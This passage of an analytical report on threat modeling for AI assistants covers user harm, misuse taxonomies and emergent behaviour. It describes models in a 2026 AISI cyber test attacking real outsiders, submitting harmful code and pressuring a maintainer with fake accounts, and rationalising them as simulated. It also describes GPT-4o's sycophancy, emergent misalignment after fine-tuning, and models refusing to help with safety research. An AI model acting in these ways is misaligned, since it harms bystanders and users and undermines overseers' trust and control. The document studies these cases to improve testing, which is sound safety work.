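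These users are also hard to identify because they are rare. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the users who show signs of psychosis or mania and 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, about 700 show such signs. The detector flags 630 of them, along with 9,993 of the other 999,300 users.

Precision = 630 / (630 + 9,993) = 5.9%

Recall = 630 / 700 = 90%

Sixteen out of every seventeen flags would be false alarms. OpenAI describes the same tradeoff and says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. The assistant's response to a flag should therefore be harmless to a user who is fine, such as mentioning a helpline rather than locking the account.

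### Categories a tester can mark

A tester cannot mark a reply against a word like "dependence" until somebody says what counts as a failure. OpenAI writes detailed guides for this, which it calls taxonomies. They describe what a sensitive conversation looks like and which replies are desirable or undesirable. For the example assistant, a team might define five categories along these lines:

| Category | A reply fails if | A possible test |
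|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice | Following it would probably hurt this user, and nothing in it warns them | Ask about doses as users of different ages with different illnesses |
| Reinforcing delusion or self-harm | It treats an unfounded belief as true, or encourages or assists self-harm | Simulate a user whose beliefs get stranger over a hundred messages |
| Dependence | It encourages the user to prefer the assistant to other people | Simulate a user who keeps cancelling on friends in order to chat |
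| Manipulation | It uses falsehood or pressure to steer the user towards somebody else's interests | Have the user turn down the hotel that pays the company a commission |
| Unsuitable treatment of minors | It gives a child something acceptable only for an adult | Repeat the other tests with signs that the user is 13 |

The evidence is best for delusion, self-harm and dependence, because OpenAI has tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. Scores improved greatly after OpenAI updated the model. But OpenAI used its taxonomies both to train the model and to grade it, so the scores mainly show that the model learned to respond as OpenAI wanted.

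Clinicians, who provided a more independent check, found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model. But they reached the same verdict on a reply only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from two people tossing coins. A score of 97% therefore suggests more certainty about what a good reply is than the clinicians had.

OpenAI chose the conversations in its suicide test because they were likely to go wrong, and it says the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Multiplying the test's 9% failure rate by 1.2 million people would therefore not give a reliable estimate of bad replies per week.

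Whether advice is dangerous can depend on who receives it. A plan for losing weight quickly may be reasonable for most adults but dangerous for someone recovering from an eating disorder. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) compares safety scores from an evaluator that knew the user's circumstances with scores from one that did not. The informed evaluator gave lower scores, and the gap was widest for the most vulnerable users. When the researchers added some of the circumstances to the user's message, as a real user might, replies to highly vulnerable users became slightly safer, but the gap remained.

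In that study, a language model evaluated each reply on the likelihood of harm, its severity and the safeguards in the reply, so the results are a model's judgements rather than observed injuries. They still give a team good reason to distrust a safety score based on anonymous questions. The company should test the same question with several invented users and report the result for the most vulnerable group separately.

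Harm that builds up slowly is harder to test for. Telling someone "I'm always here if you want to talk" is kind after a bad day, but it may contribute to harm after two hundred nights of the same conversation, even though no tester would fail any single reply. OpenAI created a set of long, difficult conversations based on real situations and estimated that its models stayed over 95% reliable in them. It has since described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

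In May 2026, OpenAI described its work on "safety summaries" and on risk that becomes clear only over time. That work covers self-harm and harm to others, but not yet dependence, which is probably the slowest harm to develop. It also conflicts with privacy, because detecting a pattern that takes months to appear requires keeping some information from the earlier months, whereas a privacy analyst would recommend deleting old conversations.

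There is less evidence on minors and manipulation. In September 2025, OpenAI announced stronger protections for teenagers and a plan to send conversations that show acute distress to a reasoning model. But its October figures do not separate teenagers from adults, so they cannot show whether younger users got better replies. They also do not measure manipulation. A team should still keep both categories, since the lawsuits against Character.AI concerned the deaths of minors, but it will have to write its own tests.

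### When the attacker shares the account

Sometimes one person uses an assistant to hurt another of its users. *Threat Me Right* (Turk, Talas and Hutchings, 2025) proposes a taxonomy called HARMS for these cases, especially domestic abuse. An abusive partner may know the password, own the device or have set up the account, and needs no technical skill. The paper cites an earlier list of five threats that abusive partners pose, and STRIDE covers two of them.

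| Category | Meaning | In the example assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Causing distress through interactions | A former partner sends forty emails a day, and the assistant dutifully summarises them |
| Access and infiltration | Gaining or extending access | A partner helps set up the account and keeps a login |
| Restrictions | Reducing somebody's access | The partner registers the user as a child, with a child's limits |
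| Manipulation and tampering | Controlling another user | The partner deletes reminders so that the user doubts their own memory |
| Surveillance | Watching somebody without their knowledge | The partner reads the conversation history |

Each category comes with questions, such as whether one user can restrict what another can do. The researchers compared the categories with STRIDE and LINDDUN and found no counterpart to harassment in either, but found that surveillance overlaps with STRIDE's information disclosure and four LINDDUN categories.

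There is little evidence that HARMS helps. Turk and colleagues applied both HARMS and STRIDE to a smart speaker and concluded that each list covered some threats better than the other. They did not ask anyone else to try HARMS. They write that gaslighting (making people doubt their own memory or sanity) does not fit well into any earlier framework, but in their own STRIDE analysis they found it under repudiation, where an attacker alters the logs to shift blame. An imaginative enough analyst can find many of these threats with STRIDE, though HARMS would still be useful to an engineer who has never thought about abusive partners.

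HARMS does not cover all harm to users, because every category involves another person. For example, no category applies if the assistant recommends a double dose without anyone's interference.

HCI HAZOP has had a little more testing. It adapts an industrial safety technique in which a group looks for ways a system could depart from its designers' intentions. In *HCI HAZOP*, Watson reports feasibility studies followed by two online pilot workshops, and considers the method promising even for people with no training. The pilots examined whether people could use the method, which is a lower standard than whether it helps them find more harms.

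### Four sentences that cover both roles

Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* takes a simpler approach, called harms modeling. The team lists everyone the product could affect, including people who are not customers, and asks what they value and how the product could hurt them. It then fills in four sentence templates. For the example assistant, the results might be:

- *Intended use:* if a user asks about a medicine, that user could take too much of it.
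- *Unintended use:* if a lonely user tries to replace friends with the assistant, that user could become more isolated.
- *System error:* if a summary leaves out a change of date, the user's father could miss his operation.
- *Misuse:* someone in debt could use the assistant to cheat a neighbour out of their savings.

Three of the templates cover harm without an attacker and one covers misuse, so a team that completes all four has to consider both roles. The misuse template also has a blank for the person harmed, so the neighbour is hard to leave out. Microsoft's harms modeling, which the company calls an "informal framework", groups harms into injuries, denial of important services, infringement of human rights, and erosion of democratic and social structures. Those categories are too broad for testing replies, but they can help at the start.

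Microsoft's guidance reports no trial of the templates. The closest thing to a trial is the Farsight experiment, in which a document based partly on Microsoft's questions made almost no difference to the number of harms people later listed unaided. The document may still have helped people while they were using it.

### Three ways to sort misuse

When the user is the attacker, a team can sort cases by topic, by the attacker's tactic, or by how much the assistant helped. The team would classify the letter to the neighbour quite differently under each method.

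| Sorted by | The letter to the neighbour | Helps a team decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Scams and fraud | Which specialists should handle it | Harmless requests share the topic |
| Tactic | Counterfeit, because the letter imitates the tax office | What to look for | New tactics have no heading |
| Help given | Small for one letter, larger for a thousand personalised ones | How strict to be | Somebody has to estimate what the user could have done alone |

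The best-known taxonomy of misuse tactics comes from *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which collected 191 cases, mostly from media reports, that appeared between January 2023 and March 2024. It separates tactics that exploit what a system can do, such as impersonation and counterfeiting, from tactics that attack the system itself, such as prompt injection and jailbreaking.

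In nearly nine in ten of the misuse cases collected, people exploited the systems' ordinary capabilities. The researchers recorded 30 uses of tactics against the systems themselves, 28 of them in research demonstrations or tests. In one of the other two, artists used a tool to stop AI companies copying their work, and in the other, someone modified a chatbot to produce uncensored text. A list of security threats would have missed most of the harmful misuse in this collection.

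The collection is biased toward misuse that makes the news, as Marchal and colleagues acknowledge. Journalists write about a faked politician's voice but rarely about a jailbreak that works quietly. The ranking of tactics also depends on the medium. Impersonation was the most common overall, at 56 of 258 recorded uses, but only three of those involved text. Among the 78 uses that did involve text, the most common tactic was producing or spreading material in bulk, with 24, so that is the better starting point for a team whose assistant only writes.

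Companies usually organise their policies by topic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output. Sorting by topic can separate uses that involve the same deception. In one of Anthropic's cases, a person in Kenya used Claude to turn prepared talking points into batches of fifty posts that were supposed to look like spontaneous public opinion, and used the same method to promote shops. By topic, the first use is political manipulation and the second is marketing.

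The third approach measures uplift, Anthropic's term for how much more harm somebody can do with the model than without it. The company looks for gains in speed, scale and depth. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) turned the idea into a score from 0 to 100 for 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. The score adds the threat the person poses, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact.

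Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero on any one of them makes the total zero. Suppose a beginner with no bad intentions accidentally gets a model to build a working attack tool. On an invented scale of 0 to 10, the person might score 0, the model's contribution 9 and the potential impact 8. Multiplying these scores gives 0 and the case is overlooked, whereas adding them gives 17 out of 30, so somebody will look at it. However, as Guru and colleagues point out, the added score no longer predicts whether an attack will succeed.

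They also sorted the accounts' activity by tactic, using MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score, at 0.27, and accounted for about 7% of the variation (0.27² ≈ 0.07). The account with the maximum score used 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. It stood out because its software let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human direction, which ATT&CK has no entry for.

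All 13,873 actions they recorded fit somewhere in the ATT&CK catalogue, but they only included accounts with enough detail to match against it, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The catalogue also had no category for how the actions were connected, which is the same weakness STRIDE per element has with the hotel attack.

### What developers report finding

Companies that run assistants can see misuse that journalists never report. Their reports since 2025 show which categories of misuse occur, but not how common each one is.

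OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company had banned and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds romance scams, among other cases. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two campaigns from China. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign and an Iranian one.

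| Report | What the cases involve |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Cyber operations, scams, surveillance and covert influence |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Romance and other scams, "virtual targeting", four covert influence operations |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Two covert influence operations |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | All seven of its areas |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Two covert influence operations |

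Covert influence appears in every report and scams in three of the five, but this does not show that they are the most common kinds of misuse. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, and a company can only report what it detects. Organised groups leave far more traces than a person who writes one cruel or fraudulent letter. None of the reports has a separate heading for domestic abuse, although harassment made up about 6% of the misuse that Marchal and colleagues recorded.

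The reports also show that a single request can reveal little about a user's intent. OpenAI says a meaningful share of the activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests for translation, code changes or websites, which could be innocent or not. Anthropic describes someone in Russia who used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses and to conceal their destination. Each request, for a price or a supplier's address, seemed mundane.

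Models tend to refuse the parts of a campaign that look bad. In one of the campaigns from June, ChatGPT declined to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident, but it wrote comments about data centres raising household electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely say the same thing. The comments were deceptive because of who was posting them, which nobody could tell from the text. OpenAI found little sign that real people engaged with the posts.

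Sometimes the assistant doesn't write the material. The Russian operation reported in October 2026 ran a fake research centre in Latin America. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), much of what the centre published seems to have been original work by employees who did not know whom they were working for. A category based on harmful output would not cover honest research used to make a front organisation look respectable.

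Models seem to be giving more help to people who misuse them. In October 2025, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given attackers new capabilities in the cyber cases it described. Eleven months later, Anthropic described individuals running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The two companies looked at different cases, so this is not a measured trend. Guru and colleagues came closer to measuring one. The share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the rise. A team that classifies misuse by how much the model helps should expect to repeat its estimates whenever the model changes.

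### One request from two people

Suppose someone asks the example assistant what makes a letter about a tax refund look genuine.

The neighbour might ask this after receiving such a letter. A good answer would tell them to ignore the phone number on the letter and ring the tax office on the number from its official website. If the assistant refuses, the neighbour has to guess. If it says the letter seems genuine, it has given dangerous advice, and the neighbour may lose their savings.

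The person in debt might ask the same question before writing the letter, and a full description of a genuine letter would then serve as instructions for forging one.

A category called "questions about tax letters", or even "scams", does not distinguish people who want to check a letter from people who want to forge one. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it for scams. Using the top of that range, suppose 400 people ask about a tax letter, of whom 300 want to check one and 100 want to forge one. Suppose also that the assistant can use context, such as earlier messages, to recognise 80 of the 100 forgers, but wrongly suspects 15 of the other 300 people.

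| Rule | Honest users refused | Forgers helped |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 300 | 0 |
| Answer everyone in full | 0 | 100 |
| Refuse when the context looks suspicious | 15 | 20 |

A team that ignores context has to choose between the first two rules. Which of the three is best depends on *k*, how many times worse it is to help a forger than to refuse an honest user. If refusing one honest user counts as one unit of harm, refusing everyone does 300 units and using context does 15 + 20*k*. The two are equal when *k* = 285/20, or about 14. Below that value, the assistant should use context. Above it, refusing everyone does less harm.

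This helps explain why companies treat topics differently. Some mistakes are tolerable when the request is for a scam letter, but *k* is enormous for help with a biological weapon, so a strict block makes sense there even though it will frustrate honest researchers. But a block on everything that could help a weapons programme would also stop a great deal of medical work. Anthropic's classifier, a program that screens requests, is meant to keep beginners from getting help with known weapons. By design, it let through two toxin projects that had largely medical aims but could also have led to harmful substances. The company concluded that in such fields a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", because it cannot reliably detect the user's intent.

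Its answer is to offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted, and it already runs a similar programme for people who defend computer systems. Vetting changes the numbers in the table by reducing the share of attackers among those who ask, so the assistant has to guess less. This works for laboratories and security firms, but not for everyday questions, such as one about a tax letter, because people won't apply for permission to ask them.

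For everyday requests, a team can also change the assistant's answer or monitor the user's later requests. The assistant can explain how to check a letter with the tax office without describing how to write one, which gives the neighbour nearly everything they need but helps a forger very little. OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging isolated exchanges. Someone who asks for a finished letter and then for forty versions with different names is unlikely to be checking a letter they received. A person in debt who makes only one request, for a fake letter to one neighbour, will probably go undetected.

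### Changes worth making

The best-supported change is to stop treating misuse as a kind of attack on the assistant. Marchal and colleagues' cases and the developers' reports come from different sources and years, and both consist largely of people using normal features to do harm. A team can add the people its users could hurt to the diagram as outside parties and ask what each could lose. It should also label each misuse threat by topic, tactic and the help the assistant gives, since each label has a different use and none takes long to add.

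For user harm, a team should add the five categories with a written definition of failure for each, then test them in long conversations and with users whose circumstances the tester knows. OpenAI's results and *Safe for Whom?* give good reasons for this kind of testing. They give much less support for the exact list of categories, and almost none for including manipulation. The HARMS questions are worth an hour for any assistant that a household might share, though the case for them rests more on argument than on evidence.

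Needless refusal should be on the list too. It harms the user, and it may also harm the neighbour who cannot find out whether a letter is real. A team that counts only the forgers it helped will conclude that refusing all 400 people is the best rule, so it also needs to count the 300 honest users that rule would refuse.

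## Whether category lists can anticipate emergent model behaviour

A team can add needless refusal to its list because people have already seen assistants refuse too much. Emergent behaviour, which nobody specified, is harder to list. There is a serious argument that no list of categories can help a team foresee it. It has four premises:

1. An analyst who works from a list pairs the known parts of a system with known categories of threat.
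2. Emergent behaviour does not belong to any one part.
3. It needs no attacker.
4. Nobody knows about it when the team designs the system.

If all four are true, an analyst can work through every pair without ever writing the behaviour down.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise describes STRIDE per element exactly. The example assistant has 51 pairs, and an analyst who sticks to them will record nothing else. The premise describes people less well, because a heading can prompt an idea that nobody has had before. Shostack wants analysts to use PHANTOM-B to prompt such ideas.

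The second premise is partly right. Everything the assistant says comes from the model, which is on the diagram, so an analyst can always write "says something harmful" next to it. But the diagram usually omits the cause, which is how the model was trained, and the effect on the user's life. A team can include some of this, as Nagaraja and Bahsi did when their healthcare diagram showed the outside repository that supplies new versions of the model.

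The third premise is true, and it is a problem for STRIDE and ATLAS, which are about adversaries. But it is not an objection to category lists in general, because OWASP's misinformation entry, PHANTOM-B's over-reliance prompt and STPA's unsafe commands all apply even when there is no attacker.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, that nobody could know about an emergent behaviour in advance. If that is true, the argument hardly needs the other three premises, and it rules out every method of prediction, including those that start from harms. But emergent behaviour is only behaviour that nobody specified, and people often foresee things that nobody specified, such as a toddler knocking over a full glass of milk. Whether anyone foresaw a particular behaviour is a factual question, and the answer differs from case to case.

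### Three ways to miss a behaviour

It helps to ask what was missing when a team failed to prevent a behaviour.

| What was missing | What happened | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| A category | No list had a heading that would lead anyone to the behaviour | A new heading, once somebody has seen the behaviour |
| A specific threat | A suitable heading existed, but nobody worked out what it meant for this product | More analysts, or more time with the same list |
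| A test | Somebody named the threat, but the team thought it unlikely or never tested for it | A test, and a person with the power to delay the launch |

A behaviour that nobody anticipated supports the argument against category lists only if no category covers it. Analysts often miss a specific threat even when the list includes its category, as the Leuven students did, and that is a failure of analysis. If they identified the threat but did not test for it, the list had already served its purpose.

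### GPT-4o's sycophancy

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began withdrawing the update the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

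OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made a model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this reward probably pushed the model towards agreeing with them. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

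This fits the second premise, because no single change caused it. But it doesn't mean a team has to examine every combination of changes. Ten changes can be combined in 1,023 ways, but a company releases only one combination, and OpenAI tested the one it released.

| Check before release | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills, personality and usefulness | Results generally looked good |
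| A trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new model |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Nothing about sycophancy, since they dealt mostly with malicious users |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |

None of the pre-launch checks measured sycophancy, and the user trial was misleading because a trial that counts approval will score flattery as an improvement. Yet OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. The company was also researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of the checks.

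OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between good metrics and the unease of a few testers. It went with the metrics, and later called that the wrong decision. Listing "sycophancy" in a threat model would have made no difference unless someone had also built a way to measure it that could block the release.

### Emergent misalignment

Sycophancy was an old worry, but in February 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication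 of humanity. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not do this.

How often it happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the well-known 20% figure comes from eight questions the original researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions those researchers had fixed in advance.

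OWASP's list already had an entry for poisoned training data, but it might not have led an analyst to predict this behaviour. Suppose the company behind the example assistant fine-tunes its model on old customer-service answers about car hire, many of them wrong. An analyst who reaches the poisoning entry will write that the assistant may give wrong answers about car hire.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a model on bad advice about car maintenance. When they asked it for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. They got similar results with bad advice on health, law, personal finance and other subjects, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. An analyst using the category headings now in use would be unlikely to predict that training on bad car advice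 could lead a model to suggest bank robbery.

The reason they give for the result being so surprising also explains why it is hard to anticipate with a list. People describe the training in words such as "insecure code" and would describe the outcome in different words, such as "generally evil". A list consists of such words, so people who use it follow the connections they already make.

Even harmless training data can lead to misaligned answers. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports the results of fine-tuning models on harmless examples and asking them Betley and colleagues' eight questions. Of the coherent answers, 54 of 918 (5.9%) were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on scatological preferences. An analyst checking for poisoned data would have no reason to flag the aesthetic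 preferences.

### What later work has explained

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns. Out of 2.1 million patterns, they identified ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest is most active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying this pattern in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable patterns in four other models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination.

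On this account, bad training examples strengthen a villainous character that the model had already learned from its pretraining text. But as of November 2026, Domingues and colleagues describe the cause as contested, with three competing explanations. They add that nobody has been able to test the three against each other, because each rests on different data, models and training methods. An analyst could still draw a question from each explanation.

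| Explanation | What goes wrong | A question for the team |
|---|---|---|
| A persona | Training strengthens an unpleasant character that the model already contains | What sort of person would give these answers? |
| Implied intent | The model generalises from the purpose that the examples suggest | What would a stranger conclude about the motives behind these answers? |
| The training process | Something in how the training runs, such as its length, causes the damage | Did we go on training after the model had learned the task? |

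The first question is adapted from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), which suggests asking "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on" and how that person might behave elsewhere. It is the most promising addition to a list because it leads an analyst to consider behaviour unrelated to car hire. Somebody who knowingly gives customers dangerous advice about brakes might well also suggest robbing a bank. The question works less well for aesthetic preferences, and nobody seems to have tested it with analysts who did not already know the answer.

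Schreiber and Goldstein's results give some support to the third explanation. They trained models on insecure code for 40 steps and saved copies along the way. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, they could have avoided it by stopping early, after the model had reached at least 90% of the intended skill. In the other two, stopping in time would have left the model at 75% and 87%.

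They also found the effect less common than its fame suggests, with only two of 12 open models, both very large, becoming consistently misaligned. The effect also depends heavily on the training data. In research they cite, the same mid-sized model showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but about 42% after training on bad medical advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls the effect brittle because seemingly minor properties of the training data, such as answer length, changed the results.

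This uncertainty complicates threat modeling because a company that fine-tunes a model cannot look up whether its model, data and settings will produce the effect, so it has to test. Testing can also mislead. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models fine-tuned on a mixture of insecure code and good examples seemed fine on the standard questions but became misaligned when their standing instructions mentioned coding.

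There is some evidence against the fourth premise even here. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could partly predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This suggests the behaviour is at least partly predictable in principle. But the researchers already knew to look for emergent misalignment, which nobody did in January 2025.

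### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The task was a game in which a model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. To learn the most the models could do, AISI tested them under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off.

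Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some of the models went outside the game and acted against real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's count of 19 such instances in 122 attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says its model Mythos 5 did this in nine of 43 runs. In the worst of them, the model submitted harmful code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security staff noticed the behaviour because of unusual data transfers, so ordinary network security caught it.

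Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this was an honest mistake. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks and inserted as many as 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so that its actions could not affect anyone.

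After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When it carried on with the task without being asked, it continued the attack, including in all 25 runs with the full 16 clarifications. With an added section that told it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the maintainer showed signs of using AI coding tools, which many real developers use. They found no invalid arguments for thinking the maintainer was real. They call this pattern motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, though they say their evidence for this cause is indirect.

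For a threat modeler, the most important finding is the gap between the model's answers about its behaviour and what it did. A team that asks its assistant whether it would ever email a stranger without permission may get a perfect answer and learn very little, so it has to give the assistant a task and observe what it does.

OWASP already had categories for this outcome, with excessive agency on its list since 2023 and rogue agents on its list for agents since December 2025. The Record reports that AISI had not anticipated the extent and severity of the behaviour, which suggests that nobody had worked out the specific threat of a model recruiting bystanders into its exercise.

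It was also not entirely new. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four earlier or separate incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems during tests. One happened in January 2026, and nobody noticed it until August. The evidence was in the company's own records when AISI ran its tests.

### Sorting the cases

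| Case | What was missing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | A test | Staff had discussed the risk, and the company's rules already discouraged it |
| Misalignment from insecure code | A specific threat | Lists covered bad training data, but nobody derived such a broad effect |
| Misalignment from harmless data | A category | No heading gives a reason to suspect such data |
| The July 2026 incident | A specific threat | Lists covered the outcome, but apparently nobody expected it in this form |

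The classification in the second row favours lists. One could argue that a heading that never brings the result to mind is no better than a missing one, and move the case down a row. Even then, the structural argument would account for only half of the rows, and these cases became well known partly because they were surprising. Less surprising failures are probably even more likely to come from a missing test or a missing threat.

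### Broad categories, limits and growing lists

Defenders of category lists can reply that a category needs to cover only the outcome. The excessive agency category does this quite well for the July incident. A team working through its three causes would have asked whether the models needed the open internet, whose permissions they held and who approved their actions, and could have done so without any theory of motivated reasoning.

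Broad categories are less useful for anticipating behaviour that consists only of what a model says. A category that covered both flattery and advice to rob a bank would be something like "harmful output", which is too general to help a tester decide what to try.

Limits on permissions need less foresight, as people who argue for containment say. AISI (2026) drew the same lesson, writing that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". The case for limits is strong, but somebody still has to decide which permissions are dangerous and check that the limits work. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access because that was normal for its tests. In Anthropic's four incidents, the company told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Permission limits also would not have made GPT-4o less sycophantic.

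A list can also grow after each surprise. OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process within days of withdrawing the update. AISI discovered its incident on 28 July and published a new test for the same behaviour on 28 September. Two months is quick, but a test added after an incident can't help the people that incident harmed. How well this approach works also depends on how well people understand the behaviour. AISI could describe an attack on a bystander precisely enough to build 100 scenarios around it. Emergent misalignment has been much harder to define. Domingues and colleagues split it into eight behaviours, such as deception and discrimination, and found that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which of these behaviours they showed.

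Some companies' safety arguments now depend heavily on their list of threats being complete enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the claim "Threat modeling is sufficient" in its case that the risk from the company's models is low. It also lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) calls the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They had read only the report, so their criticism applies to the company's argument rather than to its models.

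### What open-ended testing has found

Testers can complement a category list by exploring the model without one. In open-ended red teaming, people try whatever occurs to them and note what seems wrong. In an automated behavioural audit, a language model does much of this testing by simulating the user and the surrounding software for the model under test. AISI uses a tool called Petri for these audits. Companies can also search records of real use, as Anthropic does with Clio.

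GPT-4o's expert testers are the clearest example of people noticing a problem that planned tests missed. They could not say exactly what was wrong, and some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone, so their remarks were easy to overrule. OpenAI has since said it will let such concerns block a launch even when test results are good. It also plans to let some volunteers try certain updates early.

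Audits can reveal behaviour that the auditors weren't looking for. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. They confirmed no sabotage but found that models often refused to help with the research at all, which a test that scored only sabotage would have missed.

Real use has produced more surprises. Anthropic reviewed its model Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wider use inside the company, which was too little time to test long-running tasks. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, while staff used the model under monitoring.

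Searching records can also miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three of its four incidents. It found the fourth, from January, only while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that might have involved the internet, and found nothing else as serious. This result is reassuring only about the kind of incident the search was designed to find.

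In the most detailed audit, built after July, AISI gave each of eight models a cybersecurity task in 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often the model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver harmful code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
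| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is surprising because Anthropic, in its own assessment, had rated the two models' behaviour as roughly comparable. Part of the gap may be an artefact, since most of the Opus 4.8 runs ended early when the model ran out of room for text. Still, a general assessment can evidently miss a large difference in one kind of situation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the same audit, run before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, showed that the model attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

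But AISI knew what to look for in this audit because of the July incident, and automation let it try the same idea in a hundred settings. This approach is very useful for checking whether a known behaviour has returned in a new model, but it provides much weaker evidence that automated audits discover behaviour nobody has thought of.

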